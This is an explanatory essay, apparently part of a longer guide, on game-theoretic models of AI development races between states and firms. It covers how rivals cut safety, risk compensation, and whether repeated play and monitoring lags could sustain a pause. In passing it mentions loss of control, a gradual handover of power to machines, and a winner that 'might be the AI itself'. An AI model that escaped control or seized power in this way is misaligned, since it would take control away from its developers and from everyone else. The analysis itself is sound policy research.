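The models so far treat the rivals as equals, but Roussel and colleagues allow one of two superpowers to be ahead. In their model, a state that pauses can still win because it continues development, though more slowly and with safety first. A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends on the gap in capability, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires.

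These lead to four "worlds". In "safe harmony" both states pause, and in "preemption" both race. In "trust", a joint pause and a race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, arises only when one state is ahead.

The table shows the boundaries for two equally capable states, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The last two columns give the size of the loss from catastrophe on that scale.

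| Risk if a racing state wins | Racer's chance of beating a state that pauses | Loss at which a joint pause becomes stable | Loss at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

At a 15% risk, the two states are in a stag hunt when the loss is between 1.6 and 8.9, and they race when it is lower. If the losing state fares better and still gets 0.3, a joint pause becomes stable at a loss of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

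If one state instead has a moderate lead, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When the loss from catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races. The leader still pauses, because racing would add danger to a contest it will probably win anyway. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, and the two need no trust, since the leader would have paused in any case. Such a lead therefore makes undercutting possible when the feared loss is moderate, but makes restraint easier when the loss is large.

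The United States looks like the leader. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from Brookings, reports that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. Nobody knows how to convert these figures into the model's units. Brookings also describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficiency and adoption than in reaching AGI. If China cares less about winning than the model's laggard does, it has less reason to undercut a cautious leader.

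### How large the risk is

Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys. The median researcher put the risk of human extinction at about 5%, but in a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on that scale. Neither figure implies 15%, so it is a judgement. The surveys also did not measure the extra risk from racing, which the model requires because it treats a pause as perfectly safe.

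Reducing the risk to 5% raises the loss at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.6 to only 2.9. The increase is this small because the model also assumes that a less dangerous race is slower. If racing still gave an 82% chance of beating a state that pauses, the threshold would be 6.8. The LessWrong essay's example corresponds to a loss of 4 on this scale. At a 5% risk, that is a stag hunt under Roussel and colleagues' formulas but a prisoner's dilemma in the essay, which assumes that a side that breaks a pause is certain to win. The type of game therefore depends as much on the speed a side would gain by cheating as on how dangerous the technology is.

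The people in charge of the technology give risk estimates in the range where the game becomes a stag hunt. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". Someone who believes the risk is 10% is in a stag hunt if catastrophe is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. At the researchers' median of 5%, catastrophe has to be more than 19 times as bad.

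The essay treats 9 times as a conservative figure, since catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. A reader replied that for an individual, fast progress could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. With Bostrom's assumed lifespans, someone who thinks this way would not reach the line until the risk was 97%. Such a person is probably not in a prisoner's dilemma either, since a rival's success would bring the same medicine. They would prefer a race to a joint pause and would have no use for a treaty.

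Published estimates may also be the wrong ones to use in the formula. Most assume that many developers are racing, whereas q is the risk run by one that builds while its rival pauses. With no competitor close behind, that developer could take more care, unless it had to hurry to avoid discovery. But loss of control is only one of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four more: misuse of a system that does what it is told, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. If each of the five independently had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. A developer that considers only loss of control may therefore think it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in a stag hunt.

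### When rivals disagree about the danger

Developers act on their own estimate of the risk, even if it is wrong. Suppose one side in the LessWrong example thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. The second will build whatever the first does. The first would have kept a joint pause, but it knows its rival will build, so it builds too, expecting a payoff of −18. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race, and showing the cautious side more evidence of danger would not help, because the optimist is the one who has to change its mind.

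Roussel and colleagues think that opinion is moving towards caution. They cite statements by scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments have set up since. More recent American policy has moved the other way. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump rescinded Biden's order and that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI act as its makers intend. Officials who believe this are in a prisoner's dilemma by their own assessment of the risks, even if the scientists who disagree with them are right.

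A country's belief that its rival will race can also be self-fulfilling. If one country speeds up because it expects the other to, the other sees this and has a reason to speed up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that China was not yet racing to AGI, and that an American race could lead it to start. They took no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they thought such certainty unrealistic. In a stag hunt that is the hardest case, since the best response to a rival that is sure to race is usually to race as well.

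### How much winning is worth

The last quantity in the formula is the prize for winning. If it were 5 instead of 10 in the LessWrong example, the threshold between the two games would fall from 10% to 5.3%, close to the researchers' median estimate of extinction risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI could dominate everyone else. Dominance might require a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal the model, and AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined state. A country that saw defeat coming could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

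They illustrated their argument with a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lowered the value of a joint race to 1 because of the dangers, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lowered the value of racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about the prize, and concluded that racing was no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious state would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the value of racing alone falls below 3. Stronger doubts about the prize could lower it that far, and so could the penalties they discuss for breaking an agreement.

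Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, go further, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line and that the leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. It revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Customers also switch easily between AI products, so an early lead may not bring lasting profits.

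Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. The strongest argument that winning would bring a large prize is that an AI able to improve itself might turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast self-improvement would make it harder for the leader to keep control of the AI, so the scenario with the biggest prize may also be the riskiest.

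The evidence of fast copying comes mainly from products that anyone can buy and query. A developer that kept its best system private and used it only for its own research would give rivals much less to copy, though spies might still gain access. Past copying is therefore good evidence against lasting dominance in the market for AI products, but weaker evidence about what a state could gain by secretly breaking a pause. For that case, an analyst should model both a large and a small prize to see whether the game changes.

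## Estimate how far a race would cut safety

In the games so far, each developer had two choices, but developers can cut safety by different amounts. A developer in a hurry can skip two tests out of ten, or all ten. An analyst who expects rivals to race therefore has to estimate how much safety they would give up. That depends on how many rivals there are, how close they are in the race, and what they know about each other's progress.

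### What patent races show

Economists first modelled races that carry no risk of catastrophe. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined identical firms racing to make a discovery, with a single prize, such as a patent, for the first to succeed. Each firm pays a sum up front, which buys it some chance of making the discovery at any moment. As more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms keep paying until somebody wins. Each firm then spends more as rivals join, because a slow firm is more likely to lose and a firm that loses early stops paying. The discovery again comes sooner. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance and pay salaries as they go, so these models don't settle whether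 an extra rival would make each developer spend more.

How hard rivals race also depends on how close they are. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, explains that a follower with no hope of catching up may as well drop out. When Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck, the leader tried harder than the follower, and both tried harder as the gap closed. Other assumptions can change these results. For example, if a firm's past research keeps helping it, the leader can ease off while the follower works harder. Laboratory results are mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players put in the most effort when tied and the least when behind, but a test of the 1987 model, also titled *Racing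 with uncertainty*, gave it only limited support.

None of these models includes a disaster that hits everyone. The loser of a patent race loses only what it spent. With a dangerous technology, a race may leave developers too little time for safety work.

### A race in which cutting safety wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to the race. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

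A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its level of safety once. In this model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, and all the risk comes from competition.

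Suppose that µ is 2 and e is 1, and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two equally safe teams, each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it also has an extra 1% chance of causing a disaster whenever it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so both teams stay completely safe.

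With five teams, the same cut still adds half a point to the chance of winning, but each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk costs it just 0.002. The teams keep cutting. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the AI is less likely to work, and they stop when s is down to 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, with n teams,

s = µ / (e × n)

unless this is above 1, in which case the teams are completely safe.

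If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it keeps most of its precautions, while a weak team has to gamble. The most capable team always wins, so the risk is high only if all the teams are weak.

If all teams know each other's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it, so the leader's safety equals the gap divided by e. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

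| | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows every capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The table can show the direction and rough size of each effect. Going from two teams to five makes a large difference in every row, and so does halving the enmity. The figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ for AI and the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The 0% for two teams at enmity 1 is also sensitive to µ, and becomes 25% if µ is 1.5 instead of 2.

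### Why more information can raise the risk

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If it learns that its rival is 0.3 behind, it cuts its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the rival's capability were 0.4 instead, the gap would be more than 1, and a leader who knew this could be completely safe.

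More information raises the risk on average because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. The difference grows when skill matters more than cutting corners. If µ is 10, the risk with two teams is 1.3% when each knows only its own capability and 9.7% when each also knows the other's. With five teams, the figures are 0.5% and 22%. So extra teams can reduce the risk if capabilities are secret and skill matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations and generally recommended merging them.

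In this model, the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a part. In their version, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the decisiveness of the race. For example, take two equally capable states, one of which gives up 10 percentage points of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, to 65% if m is 6, and to 88% if m is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because cutting corners buys more.

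Whether states should know each other's strength depends on decisiveness (m), which is higher when luck matters less. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters a lot, two close rivals who know each other's strength realise that cutting corners gains them little, so they take more care. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps cutting corners, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

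Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that if Soviet leaders had credibly revealed how few they had, there might have been no dangerous race. But by 1965, four years after learning of its lead, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. A model in which a large, visible lead makes states relax doesn't explain that. The size of the build-up also doesn't measure how carefully the country made the weapons.

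The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had grown to 0.4% of American GDP. The project went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he would have done nothing to help build the bomb.

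Developers may also cut corners because they wrongly believe a technology is nearly finished, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against exaggerating how fast and certain progress is. An analyst should ask how much developers think a small lead is worth, since that belief determines how much safety they give up.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is optimistic if every developer runs dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extended the model so that the loser's precautions count as well. The two teams stayed completely safe in the earlier model when neither knew its own or the other's capability. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the extended model's formula implies that both teams cut their safety to 50%, which raises the chance of disaster from 0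 to 50%. This is because each team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, but they still lower its chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. In their model, a state that cares a lot chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against one like itself. The researchers expected democracies to be more careful than autocracies on average, so a democracy's past caution may be a poor guide to how it would act in a race against an autocracy.

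### Why a state that is behind gambles

In the models above, states choose how safe to be only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting has a benefit because a state that learns enough can deploy the technology with no risk.

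A laggard might deploy now rather than wait. Suppose that a disaster would do it 100 units of harm, that losing the race would do it 50, and that it would certainly lose if it waited. If it deploys its best version now, there is an 11% chance of disaster, a 29% chance of winning and a 60% chance that neither happens and it later loses. The expected harm is 0.11 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 41, which is less than 50, so it deploys. If losing did only 20 units of harm, the expected harm from deploying would be 11 + 12 = 23, so it would wait. It would also wait if losing did 50 units of harm but its version had only a 4% chance of winning, since the expected harm from deploying would then be 11 + 0.85 × 50 = 53.5.

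A laggard is therefore dangerous when it fears defeat and is capable enough to have a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compared it to a runner who is some way behind and can win only by cutting a corner. If the laggard catches up, it can match its old performance with a version of the technology that it understands better, at a much lower risk. The overall danger then falls, whereas closing the gap raised the danger in Armstrong's model, where knowing more about the technology doesn't make it safer to use. The leader may also deploy early to finish the race before a desperate rival causes a disaster.

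If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues thought it might be more effective to reduce enmity or discourage both sides from deploying the technology than to help either side in the race. They were wary of other countries helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, even though their findings may seem to support both.

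### How safety research can backfire

A safer technology is also more tempting to use. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and a version that a state understands well has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time the state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing one, neither the leader nor the laggard will use it. Both wait, and if they draw level before either has mastered the technology, they deploy the safer version. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out to about 4%.

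Now suppose that research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. Both states deploy it at once, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Even if research cut the risk to 5%, the overall chance would be about 5%, still slightly higher than before the research. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. As discussed earlier, a selfish lone developer may also launch sooner if its system is safer, but rivalry makes the problem worse because one state's decision to deploy puts pressure on the other.

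Bitter rivals, by contrast, may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer reduces the overall risk. Safety research is most likely to backfire when states are holding back from using a technology and a small safety improvement would persuade them to use it. Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers could sometimes wait to share their results until they have made the technology much safer, or could work on the safety of a less powerful version that states might use instead. Both suggestions require knowing how close a state is to changing its mind, which an outside researcher can rarely judge.

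### Why firms may race at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

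In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms doesn't exceed a critical level. Beyond that level, firms still race even though the winner can expect a loss. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

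In an invented example, building AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm. The risk of catastrophe is 30% with four firms and 35% with five. With four, the winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. With five, it is 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 200 = −5, so four is the critical number.

However, none of the five firms has a reason to leave the race. Each has a one in five chance of winning, which would give it −5, and a four in five chance of losing to a rival, which would give it −70 on average, so it can expect −57. If it left, the risk would fall to 30%, but it could no longer win and could expect −60. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0. This may be why the head of a company can warn about a technology, ask for regulation and keep investing in it. UChicago Harris quotes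 Bueno de Mesquita as saying that such calls for regulation "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint".

The critical number also determines whether restricting chips or other resources is wise. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that rationed chips in an industry with only two or three developers could therefore reduce safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would reduce the pressure to hurry, though mergers between rivals raise questions of competition law.

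Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a public project can help if it puts safety ahead of speed, even though it adds another competitor. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is now pursuing something similar. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious, which could be hard for a government that believed a hostile state was about to win the race.

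### What depends on the assumptions

Enmity, meaning how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win, never makes the race safer in any of the three models that include it. An analyst who can estimate only one thing should probably estimate enmity. More rivals also usually make the race more dangerous, except when capabilities are secret and skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Models differ on whether one developer can make a race safer by being more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leader that added precautions would lose its place to the runner-up. The main reason for the difference is that the slightest lead decides the race in Armstrong's model. When a lead only improves the odds, a careful developer gives up less of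 its chance of winning, and rivals have less reason to take advantage of its restraint.

The risk estimates also assume that a developer cannot respond to what its rival did earlier. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each developer chooses only once. Stafford and colleagues allow many periods but consider only strategies that depend on the current state of the race, so a developer can't punish its rival for an earlier breach. Developers who can watch each other over time might hold back more than any of these models predict. But Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium when there are several, and actual rivals could easily end up in a worse one.

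All the models assume that more safety means less speed or performance, which is only partly true of AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is hard to separate from improving the product. Customers don't want a system that makes costly mistakes, so fierce competition should make firms invest in preventing many kinds of accident. The paper also argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. An analyst should therefore estimate the effect on each kind of safety separately, because a race may preserve or even improve the safety that customers notice while cutting precautions against a catastrophe that none of them has experienced.

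## Test whether rivals could restrain each other without a government

Unlike the players in the race models above, developers release one system after another and can respond to what their rivals do. A developer that expects its rival to respond to a breach may keep an agreement out of self-interest, even without an outside authority to enforce it. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if every party gains by keeping it.

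### How repeated play can sustain restraint

The political scientist Robert Axelrod came to game theory through an interest in international politics and the risk of nuclear war. In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he asked how egoists could come to cooperate without a central authority. Axelrod (1992) summarized his answer in *Citation Classic Commentary*, writing that reciprocity can keep cooperation stable if "the shadow of the future is long enough".

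Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other for 200 rounds. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each program got 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, but if only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

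Suppose two developers play this game with no fixed end, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. If both always cooperate, each gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30. Now suppose each threatens to defect forever if the other defects once, a strategy known as a grim trigger. A developer that defects then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14 with the same weighting. The threat deters defection as long as each round counts for at least half as much as the one before.

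The threat of retaliation stops working if the victim is slow to notice a defection. A developer that defects unseen for six rounds gets 28.7, less than the 30 it would get by cooperating, but if it goes unseen for seven, it gets 30.9. The victim must also be willing to retaliate. It would be willing here, because the best response to a rival that always defects is to defect too. Restraint therefore requires developers to value future payoffs enough, detect breaches soon enough, and make credible threats to retaliate.

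In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved more generally that if two players are patient enough and the game never ends, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. The theorem shows that permanent restraint is possible, but it doesn't show that restraint is likely, because permanent racing and many lopsided deals are possible under the same conditions.

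### Whether a race with a winner has later rounds

Cooperation can unravel when both players can foresee the last round. Neither has a future to protect in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the Chainstore Paradox. Axelrod (2000) relied on players not knowing when the game will end, although Tit for Tat won a tournament in which every game had exactly 200 rounds.

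The unravelling also depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, developers can promise to show restraint in that round if a rival has behaved well and to race if it has not. Both promises are credible because mutual restraint and racing are both equilibria. Benoît and Krishna (1998) unified the folk theorems for finite and infinite games in a model where cooperation depends on whether players face a severe enough threat at the end of the game. The threat of a race that could kill everyone would probably be severe enough.

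*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the first developer of superintelligence could end the game, leaving nobody able to retaliate. According to the essay, the folk theorem requires some chance that the game will go on forever. That requirement is too strict, because a game with a 10% chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, but the next round still counts for 90% as much as this one, as in the example above.

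The essay is more convincing when it points out that a player chooses this ending in order to win. Suppose a developer that defects also has a 30% chance of winning outright before its rival can respond, and that a final victory is worth 100. Defecting is then worth 5 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 38.3, which is more than the 30 from restraint. A reader replied, much as Grace did, that the winner might be the AI itself. If more than 31% of these victories were catastrophes worth nothing, defecting would be worth less than 30 and restraint would again be the better choice.

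The essay concludes that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence may be. It relies on minimax regret, a rule for choosing the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. The worst regret from pausing is that a rival cheats and wins, and the worst regret from cheating is getting caught and punished. This leaves out the regret of having caused a catastrophe. In reply to the comment, the author accepted that the danger makes victory a gamble, but the argument still assumes that the gamble is worth taking. Whether it is worth taking is the same question that separated the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt.

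A catastrophe would also end the rivalry, and that prospect makes restraint easier. Suppose developers A and B from the invented case face the same choice with every new generation of systems. If a catastrophe ruined only the current generation, a grim trigger would deter cheating as long as they valued the next generation at least 57% as much as the current one. Because a catastrophe would also wipe out all later generations, valuing the next generation 41% as much is enough.

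*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that if its conditions hold, the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. That result covers a single round, so threats to retaliate in later rounds might still restrain rivals. But the paper also argues that rivals would probably not notice a breach in time, because developers can train models in secret and may not recognise a dangerous capability until they have built it.

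### A safe speed that two firms could keep

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI development by two firms that can respond to each other at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

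Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate may be constant or rise with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed g, which keeps the frontier at the threshold.

A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α (alpha) is how strongly its own progress raises its profits and β (beta) is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance.

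If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. Pacing together is therefore the better outcome for both when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth that both give up by slowing down.

A higher cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. By slowing to speed g, the leader can keep the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. The rival advances just as fast either way, so by slowing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth and avoids the hazard λ. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader is better off slowing temporarily, even if the rival never slows.

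With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's payoff per unit of its current profits when the firms start level at the threshold, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is constant.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
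| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing as attractive as it is under the rising hazard. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the leader does better by slowing down than by racing. The leader's better choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the model does not determine which expectation will prevail.

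Restraint can also come too late. Two level firms that are already above the threshold have to pause and run a risk until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would do so only if the wait were shorter than about 0.12 time units. If it were longer, they would race, even though they would have been willing to pace from the threshold.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.7. Raising β to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff to 0.25 but leaves the second at 1. Firms that damage each other more gain more from joint restraint, but each is just as tempted to race if it expects the other to race.

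In these equilibria, the firms' choices depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now, not on who broke a promise earlier. Firms could instead use a grim trigger, which punishes any departure from pacing with a permanent race. Below the upper cutoff, this works under exactly the same condition, that both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. Cooperation isn't always safe, because firms that are patient enough can sometimes earn more by taking turns pushing beyond the threshold than by pacing, at some risk to everyone.

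### How soon a rival must find out

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms keep new systems hidden for a time L before releasing them. Profits and risks begin with the release, which is also when the rival finds out what the firm has built. This delay is the monitoring lag. If a firm starts racing while its rival paces, and the rival races as soon as it finds out, the cheat's payoff is

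B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

where r is the discount rate, and time s runs from the first release of a system built by cheating. The first part covers the time before the rival's response takes effect, when the rival is still advancing only at speed g. The second covers the race that follows, in which the cheat keeps a permanent lead of (1 − g)L. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and λ = 0.7, the two rates in brackets are 2.2 and 2.7, so

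B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.2L)) / 2.2 + e^(−2.2L) / 2.7 = 0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2L)

The payoff from cheating is 0.370, the same as from a race, if the rival responds at once, and 0.4545 if the rival never finds out. The payoff from pacing is 0.400. If the rival responds after a delay L, cheating and pacing have equal payoffs when e^(−2.2L) = 0.0545 / 0.0842 = 0.648, which gives L = 0.197. So firms will keep pacing only if each can see what the other has built within about 0.2 time units. A firm that hides its cheating for that long builds a lead that raises its profits about 10% above those in a level race, for as long as the race lasts.

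The same calculation for other hazards gives the longest lag that pacing can survive.

| Hazard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | any |

These lags are hard to convert into months. If a time unit is a year, 0.2 units is about ten weeks, but a discount rate of 3 then means 300% a year, far higher than any normal firm's. If a unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30% a year and the lag is two years, but then two firms racing side by side see their profits grow by only about 10% a year, which is slow for AI. The model is more useful for showing that the tolerable lag rises steeply with the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

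Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two states and found that the longer it lasts, the less time there is to respond to a secret restart. In the model, one state is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the laggard secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it restarted on the first day. Inspections that are fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow, even though the visible gap between the two states has not changed.

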